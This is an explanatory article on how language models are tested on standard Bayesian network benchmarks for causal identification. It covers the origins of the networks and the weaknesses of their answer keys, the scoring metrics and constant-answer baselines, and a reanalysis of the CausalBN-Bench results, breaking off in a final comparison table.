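# How well language models identify causal relations in standard Bayesian network benchmarks

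## What are the benchmark networks, and what is a model asked about them?

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a probability table for each variable given the variables that point to it. Statisticians and computer scientists developed these networks in the 1980s, largely to build programs that could give medical or technical advice under uncertainty. Some of the published networks later became standard tests for algorithms that infer cause and effect from data. Researchers have recently begun to test large language models such as GPT-4 (programs trained on very large amounts of text) on the same networks. In this task, called causal identification, they give the model the names of the variables, ask which variables cause which, and compare the answers with the published arrows.

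### A network of five variables

The Cancer network, from Korb and Nicholson's textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence*, has only five variables. It is based on the story of a patient with dyspnoea (shortness of breath) who worries about lung cancer. Smoking and air pollution are risk factors, and an X-ray can show formations in the lungs. The graph has four arrows, or edges. Pollution and smoking each point to cancer, and cancer points to the X-ray result and to dyspnoea.

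Each variable also has a probability table. Pollution and smoking have nothing pointing to them, so one number is enough for each. Cancer needs four numbers, one for every combination of pollution and smoking. The X-ray result needs two (the chance of a positive X-ray with cancer and without it), and so does dyspnoea. These ten numbers fix the probability of every possible patient through the rule

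P(pollution, smoking, cancer, X-ray, dyspnoea) = P(pollution) × P(smoking) × P(cancer | pollution, smoking) × P(X-ray | cancer) × P(dyspnoea | cancer)

where the bar means "given". Without the graph, five yes/no variables would require 31 numbers. The saving comes from the missing arrows. Once a doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, the patient's smoking adds nothing to the prediction of the X-ray, because the graph has no arrow from smoking to the X-ray.

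An edge means "is a direct cause of", and whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the network includes. In the Cancer network, smoking is an indirect cause of the X-ray result because it affects the result only through cancer. If cancer were left out, the network would need an edge from smoking to the X-ray result, even though the underlying biology would be the same.

Following the arrows of a Bayesian network never leads back to the starting point, which makes the network a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, impose this condition to avoid inconsistencies in the calculation. Real systems with feedback do not meet it, which is a problem for one of the benchmark networks below.

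Erasing the arrowheads leaves the skeleton of the graph, which records which variables have a direct link and omits which way the influence runs. Any three variables joined by two edges form one of three patterns, and Cancer contains them all:

- Smoking → cancer → X-ray is a chain. Smokers have more positive X-rays, but among patients who all have cancer, smoking and the X-ray result are unrelated.
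- X-ray ← cancer → dyspnoea is a fork, in which cancer is the common cause. The two symptoms tend to occur together, and again the association disappears among patients with the same cancer status.
- Pollution → cancer ← smoking is a collider, in which cancer is the common effect. Here the pattern reverses. Pollution and smoking are unrelated in the whole population, but they become related among cancer patients, since a patient who never smoked is more likely to owe the disease to pollution.

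### Why data often cannot fix the direction of an arrow

A chain and a fork cannot be distinguished from observational data alone. A chain A→B→C gives the joint probability P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B). Since P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B), this equals P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B), the formula for the fork A←B→C. Applying the same identity to B and C gives the reversed chain A←B←C. All three graphs therefore fit any set of observations equally well, however many records are collected. Only a collider, A→B←C, makes A and C independent until B is known.

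An algorithm that learns from observations can therefore find the skeleton, orient the colliders, and then orient any other edge for which one direction would create a new collider or a loop. These steps orient every edge in the Cancer network. Pollution and smoking form a collider at cancer, and the remaining two edges must point away from cancer, because an edge pointing into it would create another collider that the data do not show. In many other graphs, some edges stay undirected no matter how large the sample is. To orient them, a researcher needs either an experiment that changes one variable and measures the other, or prior knowledge of what the variables are.

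### The fifteen networks

Most studies take their networks from bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a website that accompanies Marco Scutari's R package bnlearn. It gathers networks from textbooks, research papers, software packages and an older collection, Hebrew University's *Bayesian Network Repository*, which was compiled to make results reproducible and methods comparable. The networks range from 5 variables to more than 1,000. The table lists the 15 used in *CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the largest single test of language models on such networks, with variable and edge counts from the bnlearn repository.

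| Network | Field | Origin | Variables | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Lung cancer diagnosis | Textbook example | 5 | 4 |
| Earthquake | Causes and consequences of a burglar alarm | Textbook example | 5 | 4 |
| Survey | Choice of transport | Textbook example | 6 | 6 |
| Asia | Chest clinic | Invented example, 1988 | 8 | 8 |
| Sachs | Protein signalling in immune cells | Experiments and prior biology, 2005 | 11 | 17 |
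| Child | Heart disease in newborn babies | Interviews with a clinician | 20 | 25 |
| Insurance | Insurance applications | Research model | 27 | 52 |
| Water | Water purification plant | Preliminary expert model | 32 | 66 |
| Mildew | Fungicide use in wheat | Preliminary expert model | 35 | 46 |
| Alarm | Monitoring of emergency patients | Expert model, 1989 | 37 | 46 |
| Barley | Barley yields | Preliminary expert model | 48 | 84 |
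| Hailfinder | Hail in northern Colorado | Expert model | 56 | 66 |
| Hepar II | Liver disease | Expert model | 70 | 123 |
| Win95pts | Printer faults in Windows 95 | Troubleshooting model | 76 | 112 |
| Pathfinder | Lymph node pathology | Expert model | 109 | 195 |

The 15 networks in the table are still the most commonly used, but there are larger collections. *bnRep* (Leonelli, 2024) offers more than 200 networks from academic publications, and *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) combines 14 networks from public repositories with 21 from papers.

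### Where the answer keys came from

Child's construction is the best documented. Spiegelhalter and colleagues worked with Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where junior doctors had to make a preliminary diagnosis of "blue" babies from information other hospitals gave by telephone. The researchers asked a clinician which physiological features distinguish similar diseases and what clinical consequences those features have, and they drew the graph on paper. They informally interpreted links as direct causation, an idea clinicians found intuitive. To check an absent link, they asked whether knowing a variable's direct influences made the others irrelevant.

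The researchers later removed an edge from the distribution of hypoxia (lack of oxygen) to upper-body oxygen because it was unrealistic, and reversed an edge between age and disease. At first age pointed to disease, since rates of each disease differ by age. In the final version, disease and a variable for whether the baby is sick both point to age, because "age" means age at presentation and the researchers wanted to model when distant paediatricians refer a case. A language model that sees only the words "disease" and "age" may well reject the idea that the first causes the second, and be marked wrong. The researchers admitted that the direction of some arrows was unclear. Birth asphyxia, for instance, is a possible cause of one of the six diseases in the network and a possible effect of the others.

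Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter made up the Asia network in 1988 to illustrate a method of calculation, and MultiBUGS's *Asia*, a worked example for a statistics program, describes it as a fictitious expert system. In the network, a visit to Asia raises the chance of tuberculosis, and smoking raises the chances of lung cancer and bronchitis. An artificial variable, "either", is a logical OR that is true when the patient has tuberculosis, lung cancer or both. Tuberculosis and lung cancer point to "either", which points to the X-ray result and to dyspnoea. Bronchitis points to dyspnoea directly.

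The answer "lung cancer directly causes an abnormal X-ray" is marked correct for the Cancer network but wrong for Asia, where the influence passes through the variable "either". Scutari's manual for the bnlearn package, *Bayesian Network Structure Learning, Parameter Learning and Inference*, describes "either" as "tuberculosis versus lung cancer/bronchitis", although the graph in the same manual has no edge from bronchitis to it.

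Specialists built most of the larger networks for practical purposes. Alarm was meant to supply alarm messages for patient monitoring, and Pathfinder led to a commercial diagnosis system. Aalborg University's *Bayesian networks*, the page of the group that distributed Barley, Mildew and Water, labels all three as preliminary models. Water consists of four identical copies of one small network, each representing fifteen minutes of a purification plant's operation.

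### Sachs, the exception

The Sachs network is based on laboratory work by Karen Sachs and colleagues, who measured the levels of eleven proteins and lipids in individual human immune cells. According to *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data*, they ran nine experiments, two purely observational and seven with a chemical that activated or inhibited a particular molecule. Interventions provide information about causal direction that observations lack. If blocking one molecule changes a second, but blocking the second does not change the first, the arrow runs from the first to the second.

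The team then searched for a graph by computer. *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model* (Ramsey and Andrews, 2018) reports that the team repeated a heuristic search 500 times from random starting graphs and kept the edges that appeared in at least 85% of the results. The resulting graph had 17 edges. Fifteen were well established in the biological literature, and at least one study supported each of the other two. The search missed three edges that biologists expected.

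At least two graphs could be treated as correct, the one the computer found and the one biologists expected, and researchers do not all use the same one. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* uses a version with 20 edges. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) also restores the three missing edges, and it follows expert opinion on the direction of a fourth, between the molecules PIP3 and PLCγ, which the computed graph reverses. A language model that gives the biologists' direction for that edge is marked wrong under the 17-edge graph but right under the second paper's graph.

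Biologists believe that PIP3, PLCγ and PIP2 influence each other in a feedback loop, which a DAG cannot contain. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) deletes the edge from PIP3 to PLCγ for this reason. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) puts the usual variation between studies at one or two edges. Ramsey and Andrews call the ground truth "somewhat unclear" and would leave the edge between the proteins PKC and PKA undirected. Three edges are almost a fifth of a 17-edge answer key, so small differences between published Sachs scores mean little unless the studies used the same version.

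### In what sense a key is true

For an algorithm that learns from data, the origin of a network hardly matters. Researchers usually draw artificial records from the network's own probability tables and ask the algorithm to recover the graph. The graph is then true by construction, since it generated the records, and the invented Asia serves as well as any other. (Sachs is again the exception, because its records come from real cells.)

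A language model that receives only names has no such records. The answer key is correct for the model only to the extent that the network's author judged the world correctly, chose the level of detail that a reader of the names would assume, and meant the arrows causally. But arrows are not always meant causally, and *Learning Bayesian Networks with the bnlearn R Package* (2009), Scutari's introduction to the software, defines them as probabilistic dependencies. The repository also does not guarantee that the arrows are causally correct. Its maintainer checked the files for consistency, confirming that probabilities sum to one and that no variable depends on a missing one.

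Zhou and colleagues describe their 15 networks as real-world datasets with vetted ground-truth graphs. That description is too generous for at least Cancer and Asia, and it goes beyond what the distributors claimed for Barley, Mildew and Water. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) calls the Sachs network a "ground-truth proxy", which is a better description. Most edges in these networks are sensible and uncontroversial. But when a model's answer differs from the reference graph, the model may be wrong, or its answer may be a reasonable alternative to a choice made by the network's creators.

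### Names without data, data without names

Babakov and colleagues formally define the language-model task as finding the set of edges that forms the graph, given only the names of the variables. In practice, researchers often also provide details such as a sentence on the subject of the network or a clearer version of each name. They ask in two main ways. In pairwise questioning, they ask about two variables at a time. For example, *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) gives the model three options: rain causes the grass to be wet, wet grass causes rain, or neither causes the other. In whole-graph prompting, they give the model all the variables at once and ask for a complete list of edges.

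The number of variable pairs grows quickly with network size, from 10 in Cancer to 666 in Alarm and 5,886 in Pathfinder. Darvariu and colleagues point out that a question naming only two variables can also omit information needed to answer it. For example, whether smoking is a direct cause of an abnormal X-ray depends on whether cancer is among the variables. They therefore tested prompts that list all the variables before the question.

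Zhou and colleagues use separate tests to ask models whether two variables are directly linked in either direction, what the skeleton is, and which way the causation runs. They also ask about indirect relations, such as whether one variable is a remote ancestor of another or whether the two share a common cause.

The statistical task starts from the opposite end. The input is a table of numbers, with a column for each variable and a row for each record. For Alarm with 500 records, that is 37 columns and 500 rows. Structure-learning algorithms, the statistical methods that infer a graph from such a table, are mainly of two types. Constraint-based algorithms test which variables are independent given which others and remove edges accordingly. Score-based algorithms search through possible graphs for one that fits the records well. Neither type uses the meaning of the column headings. If someone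 replaced "smoking" and "bronchitis" with X1 and X2, the algorithm would return the same graph, whereas a language model with only X1 and X2 to read would have nothing to go on. (A model may also have met the published graph itself in its training text, which is a separate problem.)

Edges that are hard to orient in one of the two tasks can be easy in the other, as the Asia network shows. Observations cannot orient three of its eight edges, even in principle. These edges connect the visit to Asia with tuberculosis, smoking with lung cancer, and smoking with bronchitis. The records are equally compatible with tuberculosis causing the trip, but anyone who understands the words will reject that because the trip came before the illness.

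The artificial variable, "either", has the opposite effect. Scutari notes that standard learning algorithms fail to recover the true structure of Asia because "either" has probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Its value is fully determined by whether the patient has tuberculosis and whether the patient has lung cancer. Given those two variables, "either" adds no information about the X-ray, so an independence test will find no direct link between them. A language model can place the edges into the variable from the label "either tuberculosis or lung cancer" alone.

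## How are the answers scored, and what would a constant answer score?

Researchers compare a model's answers with the published graph one ordered pair of variables at a time. Smoking and cancer make two ordered pairs, because "smoking directly causes cancer" and "cancer directly causes smoking" are separate claims. A network with n variables has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the Cancer network, with five variables, has 20. The published graph has edges for four of them, so the right answer for the other 16 is "no".

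Each answer belongs to one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an edge that the model claims and the key contains, and a false positive (FP) is a claimed edge that the key lacks. A false negative (FN) is an edge that the model misses. A true negative (TN) is a pair with no edge in either graph. Four common scores are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
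- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of claimed edges that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real edges that the model claims.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. With precision 0.2 and recall 1, F1 is 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.6. F1 does not count true negatives, so a model gets no credit for the many pairs it correctly leaves unconnected.

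### Distances between graphs

Two other scores measure how far the model's whole graph is from the answer key, so lower is better. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the model's graph into the key. It is a standard score for structure-learning algorithms. *Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function* (Constantinou, 2019) reviewed 137 papers in that field and found that 29 used SHD and 12 used precision and recall.

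Studies disagree about whether SHD should count a reversed edge as one error or two. If a model claims that the X-ray result causes cancer, one reversal repairs the graph, which suggests counting one error. But the model has also answered two questions wrongly, with a false positive for X-ray → cancer and a false negative for cancer → X-ray. If a reversal counts as two errors, SHD equals FP + FN.

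Babakov and colleagues count a reversed edge as two errors. They used the Causal Discovery Toolbox, a software package whose documentation, from FenTechSolutions, lists two as the default and one as an option. Another package, gCastle, adds up extra, missing and reversed edges (*Source code for castle.metrics.evaluation*), so a reversal counts as one error. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018) also counts it as one. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a false edge a weight of 1, a reversed edge 1/3 and a missing edge 1/4. Two published SHD values are comparable only if the studies used the same rule, and for a model that often gets directions wrong, the values can differ by nearly a factor of two.

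Because larger networks leave room for more errors, Babakov and colleagues report normalised SHD, which is SHD divided by the number of true edges. On this measure, a graph with no edges scores 1 on any network. In *Metrics for the Evaluation of Learned Causal Graphs Based on Ground Truth*, Rehak, Falkenstein and colleagues divide their own version of the distance by n(n − 1), where n is the number of nodes. On that scale, a graph with no edges scores 0.2 on the Cancer network.

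Peters and Bühlmann's structural intervention distance (SID) counts the ordered pairs of variables for which a graph can give a wrong prediction of how changing one variable affects the other. It assumes an analyst who has unlimited observational data but no experiments. The analyst looks up the direct causes of the changed variable in the graph and adjusts for them, which means comparing only cases that are alike in those causes. SID runs from 0 to n(n − 1). If the graph has no edges, for example, the analyst adjusts for nothing. Because X-ray results and dyspnoea are correlated, the analyst then wrongly concludes that changing an X-ray result would change a patient's breathing.

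### Five sets of answers on the Cancer network

The table applies all these scores to five possible sets of answers.

| Answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD | Normalised SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to every question | 0.80 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| "Yes" to every question | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 16 | 4 | undefined |
| "Yes" to all eight true causal statements | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
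| All four edges, with cancer → X-ray reversed | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 or 2 | 0.25 or 0.5 | 5 |
| All edges except cancer → X-ray | 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

(Precision is undefined for a model that claims no edges, because the formula divides by zero. Constantinou treats F1 as undefined in that case too, but the simplified formula gives 0. SID is undefined for "yes" to everything, because those answers form loops.)

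The eight true causal statements are the four edges and the four indirect effects, in which pollution and smoking each affect the X-ray result and dyspnoea by causing cancer. A model that affirms these eight and denies the other twelve gets every causal relation in the network right. It has the same accuracy and SHD as a model that denies everything, including that smoking causes cancer, but the two models differ on F1 and SID.

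The tie follows from the formulas. If E is the number of true edges, the model misses E − TP of them, so SHD = FP + FN = E + FP − TP when a reversal counts as two errors. An empty graph has an SHD of E, so a model beats it only if TP is larger than FP, meaning more than half of the edges it predicts are right. The same condition applies to accuracy, which equals 1 − SHD / n(n − 1). The model with the eight true statements predicts four edges that are in the key and four that are not, so it ties with the empty graph on both measures.

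Constantinou gives a similar example of a network with ten variables and ten edges. A graph with five correct edges and five false ones has an SHD of 10, the same as a graph with no edges. He objects that the empty graph is useless in practice, yet would look 99% accurate on a network in which 1% of pairs are edges. This is a practical problem for language models, which can score far worse than an empty graph. Zhou and colleagues report an SHD of 1,225 for GPT-4 Turbo on Hailfinder, where an empty graph would score 66.

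### Correct indirect causes count as errors

An answer key that lists only direct causes correctly omits smoking → X-ray. Whether a model should lose marks for claiming that link depends on the question. One of the wordings Zhou and colleagues use is "Does Var. A cause Var. B?", without the word "directly". In ordinary English, smoking does cause abnormal X-rays, but the test for direct edges counts "yes" as a false positive.

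The penalty for affirming indirect effects grows with the length of the causal chains. Asia has 8 edges but 18 true causal statements, because a visit to Asia, for example, affects tuberculosis, "either", the X-ray result and dyspnoea. A model that affirms all 18 and nothing else has an accuracy of 0.82 and an SHD of 10, while a constant "no" has 0.86 and 8. So on Asia, a model with complete causal knowledge and a natural reading of the question scores worse than a constant "no" on both measures. In a single chain of ten variables, 9 edges produce 45 true causal statements, and a model that affirms all of them has an F1 of only 0.33 and an SHD of 36.

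SID does not penalise these extra edges, because they lead the analyst to adjust for more variables than necessary, which does no harm when the data are unlimited. Any graph without loops that contains all the true edges has an SID of 0, however many others it adds, so SID is a poor test of whether a model can tell direct from indirect causes.

### The score for always saying "yes"

Let p be the share of ordered pairs that are edges. A model that always says "yes" finds every edge, so its recall is 1. Of the edges it claims, a share p are real, so its precision is p. Therefore

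F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

For Cancer, p is 4/20 = 0.2, so always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33. When p is small, this F1 is close to 2p. The benchmark networks have about one or two edges per variable, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables. Larger networks therefore have a smaller p, and a constant "yes" scores lower on them.

| Network | Ordered pairs | Edges | Accuracy of always "no" | F1 of always "yes" | F1 of always "yes", skeleton only |
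|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Asia | 56 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Sachs | 110 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Child | 380 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Alarm | 1,332 | 46 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Hailfinder | 3,080 | 66 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Pathfinder | 11,772 | 195 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The last column applies when researchers ask only for the skeleton. This halves the number of questions but not the number of edges, so p doubles. An F1 of 0.5 on the skeleton of Cancer is lower than the constant answer's F1, while the same score on Alarm is almost four times the constant answer's F1.

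Random guessing does no better than this on average. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, calculated the expected skeleton scores for placing links at random. The number of correct links follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Expected precision equals the share of pairs that have a link in the true graph, no matter how many links the guesser claims. Expected recall rises with every extra claim, so expected F1 also rises and is highest when the guesser claims a link between every pair.

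Random guesses can score well when the true graph is dense. Petersen drew 1,000 random graphs with seven links and compared them with a true graph of eight links among five variables. The median guess had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.75.

Her calculation also gives an exact test of whether a set of links could be luck. Cancer has ten possible links, of which four are real. Someone who names four links at random gets all four right once in 210 attempts, but gets at least three right about 12% of the time, so three correct links out of four would not rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

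Larger networks give much stronger evidence that an answer is better than chance. In a study of depression and heart disease in Danish men, an algorithm chose 30 links among 22 variables, and two experts working together also chose 30. Ten links appeared in both graphs. If the experts' graph is taken as correct, the algorithm's F1 is 0.33, but Petersen calculates a probability of 0.002 that random placement would do as well.

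The same kind of control exists for SHD. For each graph its algorithm produced, *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) generated a random DAG with the same number of edges and counted how often the random one had an equal or lower SHD. This removes the advantage a method could gain just by claiming few edges. The procedure doesn't depend on where a graph came from, so it would work equally well for a language model's answers.

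### How averaging changes F1

A single F1 for several networks can be the average of each network's F1 or one F1 calculated on all the pairs pooled together. Answering "yes" to every pair scores 0.33 on Cancer and 0.07 on Alarm, an average of 0.20. Pooling the two networks gives 50 edges among 1,352 pairs and an F1 of 0.07, because nearly all the pairs come from Alarm. Neither method is wrong, but averaging gives Cancer, a five-variable textbook example, as much weight as Alarm, a model of patient monitoring.

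Some classification software can also average the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers, and the result is often called macro F1. On Cancer, the constant "no" then scores 0.44 and the constant "yes" 0.17, which reverses their order under F1 for "yes" alone. A reader who sees only "F1" in a table cannot tell which version it is.

Some of the tables by Zhou and colleagues instead give one F1 score for each network, averaged over the language models evaluated. This average shows which networks are hard for language models in general, but not how good any particular model is, because a strong model and several that say "yes" to nearly everything can produce the same mean as a group of mediocre ones.

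### Which score to use for what

Accuracy is informative when "yes" and "no" are correct about equally often, as when researchers take the true links as given and ask only which way each one points. Guessing then scores 0.5. For the full set of pairs in a large network, accuracy is nearly useless without the score for always answering "no", which is above 0.95 on Alarm.

F1 is the better choice for comparing models on the same network, as long as the always-"yes" score is reported next to it. Precision and recall are also worth reporting separately because users have different needs. A researcher who wants a list of candidate causes to check can tolerate false edges but not missing ones, so recall matters more. Someone who plans to use the model's edges as fixed constraints in a structure-learning algorithm needs precision.

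SHD is a useful estimate of how much an expert would have to correct, and normalised SHD shows whether the model has saved any work, because an answer with no edges scores 1. SHD can be misleading when the graphs differ in density. *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors* (2024), a study of diabetes, combined the results of 11 algorithms into one graph with 75 edges. By SHD, the combined graph was further from the experts' graphs than the individual algorithms' graphs were on average. The study attributes this partly to the bias of SHD, since the combined graph had more edges than most of the others.

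SID suits people who want to use the graph to estimate the effects of interventions, provided that they also have plenty of data.

For comparisons across networks, Constantinou proposes a balanced score (BSF). With one question per pair of variables, it equals the share of true edges the model finds minus the share of unconnected pairs it connects, with half credit for a reversed edge. Both constant answers score 0, and a perfect graph scores 1. The model that affirmed the eight true statements about Cancer scores 1 − 4/6 = 0.33.

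BSF also has a weakness in large networks, where each false edge lowers the score very little. Alarm has 620 unconnected pairs, so a model that finds all 46 edges and adds 62 false ones scores 0.90, although most of the edges it reports are false and its SHD is worse than that of an empty graph. Rehak and colleagues report that an earlier comparison by de Jongh and colleagues found SHD useful but advised against relying on any single score. For language models, a sensible minimum is to report precision, recall and SHD for each network, along with the scores of the two constant answers.

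## How well did 19 language models do on these networks?

Zhou and colleagues posted their test of 19 language models in April 2024 as CausalBench and later renamed it CausalBN-Bench. Wang (2024) uses the name CausalBench for a different benchmark. *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* accepted Zhou and colleagues' paper in 2026, but the newest model tested, GPT-4-Turbo, dates from November 2023.

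Zhou and colleagues name 18 models in their main text. Fifteen are open: four from the BERT family, three LLaMA models, four OPT models, two InternLM models and two Falcon models. Three are proprietary: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. The nineteenth, GPT-2, appears only in an appendix. The paper gives detailed scores for 13 of the 19. The BERT models and the smallest OPT model produced invalid output, and the paper has no scores for GPT-2.

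The results also cover only 14 of the 15 networks. Zhou and colleagues dropped the largest, Pathfinder, because the models did so badly on it. The models also did badly in exploratory tests on two even larger networks, Munin1 and Neuro, and the paper omits those results too. Any average over the remaining networks therefore overstates how well the models did.

Models had to answer every question "yes" or "no" without explanation, and the main tests included no worked examples. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable answer every time. They ran the whole test ten times and got identical scores, so the procedure is repeatable, but a model might still answer a reworded question differently.

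### Three kinds of question

The first task is about correlation, with questions such as "Are Var. A and Var. B correlated?" Zhou and colleagues mark the answers against two keys taken from the published graph. The right answer is "yes" under the "direct" key if an edge joins the two variables, and under the "indirect" key if the graph implies a correlation but no edge joins them.

The paper gives only one set of question wordings for both answer keys, so a well-informed model can't match both. In the Cancer network, nine of the ten pairs of variables are correlated (all except pollution and smoking), four through direct links and five through indirect ones. A model that correctly says "yes" to all nine gets five of its ten answers wrong under the direct key and four wrong under the indirect key.

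The second task is to identify the skeleton. One type of question asks whether two variables are directly related. The other two types add a third variable and state a relation before asking about it. For example, one prompt states that if A and B are not directly related, they are conditionally related under C, and then asks whether they are related under this condition. The premise contains the answer, so the question tests whether a model can follow a sentence, and the variable names hardly matter.

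The third task, causality, has two sets of questions. The first set consists of five general wordings. Three are symmetric: they ask whether two variables are causally related, so the order of the variables doesn't affect the right answer. The other two ask whether one variable causes or influences the other, so the order matters.

The questions in the second set are about specific patterns, such as whether A directly causes B, whether A causes something else that causes B, and whether A and B share a cause or an effect.

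### Correlation and skeleton results

For correlation, Zhou and colleagues report scores averaged over the models. F1 under the direct key falls from 0.57 on Earthquake and 0.53 on Cancer to 0.18 on Alarm and 0.13 on Hailfinder. Scores under the indirect key are almost the same, usually 0.01 or 0.02 lower. They conclude that indirect correlations are harder to recognise because they require several steps of inference. The gap is too small to support much of a conclusion, especially if the models answered the same questions in both tests.

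The models rank strangely on the skeleton task. Averaged over the 14 networks, F1 is 0.59 for InternLM-20B and 0.54 for LLaMA-7B, but only 0.39 for GPT-4-Turbo. On Earthquake, GPT-4-Turbo's skeleton F1 is 0.21 and its causality F1 is 0.70, although knowing which variables cause which should be enough to tell which are linked. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the skeleton task tests causal inference while the other tasks draw on prior knowledge, but the wording of the prompts is a simpler explanation.

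InternLM-20B's best scores are also hard to reconcile with the number of questions. On Earthquake, the accuracies of LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B, OPT-2.7B and InternLM-7B are all multiples of 1/28 (LLaMA-7B's 0.9286 is 26/28), which suggests that there were 28 questions. InternLM-20B's accuracy is 0.9985, but the highest possible accuracy below 1 with 28 questions is 0.9643.

### Causality results

The table shows F1 for the five general wordings, along with the best score of any open model.

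| Network | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.49 (LLaMA-7B) |
| Earthquake | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.46 (LLaMA-7B) |
| Survey | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.41 (LLaMA-33B) |
| Asia | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 (LLaMA-7B) |
| Sachs | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.26 (LLaMA-13B) |
| Child | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 (LLaMA-7B) |
| Insurance | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.26 (LLaMA-7B) |
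| Water | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 (LLaMA-33B) |
| Mildew | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.18 (LLaMA-33B) |
| Alarm | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 (LLaMA-33B) |
| Barley | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.51 (LLaMA-33B) |
| Hailfinder | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 (LLaMA-33B) |
| Hepar II | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.33 (LLaMA-7B) |
| Win95pts | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.23 (InternLM-20B) |

The three GPT models have similar averages of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.51. The best open model, LLaMA-33B, averages 0.31. It beats all three GPT models on Barley and Hailfinder, but the GPT models score much higher on most networks. Scores tend to fall as networks grow, though not steadily. For example, GPT-4-Turbo does better on Mildew, with 35 variables, than on Sachs, with 11.

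Some of the paper's claims about these results do not match its numbers. Each of the three proprietary models exceeds 80% accuracy on only 4 of the 14 networks, not on most of them as Zhou and colleagues write. Their claim is closer to true for one wording of the question, "Does Var. A cause Var. B?", on which these models average 83%. Zhou and colleagues also call Falcon-40B the leading open model. It has the highest average accuracy (0.42), but all three LLaMA models and OPT-66B have a higher average F1 than its 0.20.

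### Three open models answered "yes" to everything

The calculations in this subsection are not in the paper. They use its printed scores and the number of variables and edges in each network.

OPT-2.7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B have exactly the same accuracy as one another on 12 of the 14 networks. It is 0.3600 on Cancer, 0.2500 on Asia and 0.0606 on Alarm. For a network with n variables and E edges, the shared figure is always

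(n + E) / n²

A model that answers "yes" to every pair of different variables scores (n + E) / n², where n is the number of variables and E is the number of real edges. This is (5 + 4) / 25 = 0.36 on Cancer and (37 + 46) / 1,369 = 0.0606 on Alarm. The denominator is n² rather than n(n − 1), so the scoring must include the n pairs of a variable with itself, which account for the n correct answers beyond the E real edges.

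The F1 scores show that the self-pairs count as correct because the scoring enters "no" for each one in both the model's graph and the key. On Cancer, all three models have an F1 of 0.3590. If each self-pair is a correct "no", the F1 is 8/24 = 0.333 for "yes" answers and 10/26 = 0.385 for "no" answers, and their average is 0.3590. The same calculation gives the printed F1 to four decimal places on all 12 networks. The self-pairs would also count as correct if the key treated each variable as its own cause, but the average for Cancer would then be 0.26 and the F1 for "yes" alone would be 0.53.

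InternLM-7B provides a further check because it did not always answer "yes". Its accuracy and F1 on Asia are both 0.2531. The 64 pairs were each asked in five wordings, which gives 320 answers. One correct "no" and 319 "yes" answers produce exactly these two scores.

The F1 in these results is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", although Zhou and colleagues define F1 only as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their scores are not comparable with F1 scores for "yes" alone, which some studies report. A model that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0 for "yes", but a macro F1 of 0.46 on Cancer and 0.49 on Alarm.

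The table compares GPT-4-Turbo with both constant answers under this scoring. It leaves out Barley and Win95pts, where the three models' scores do not fit the formula.

| Network | Accuracy, always "yes" | Accuracy, always "no" | Accuracy, GPT-4-Turbo | F1, always "yes" | F1, always "no" | F1, GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Earthquake | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
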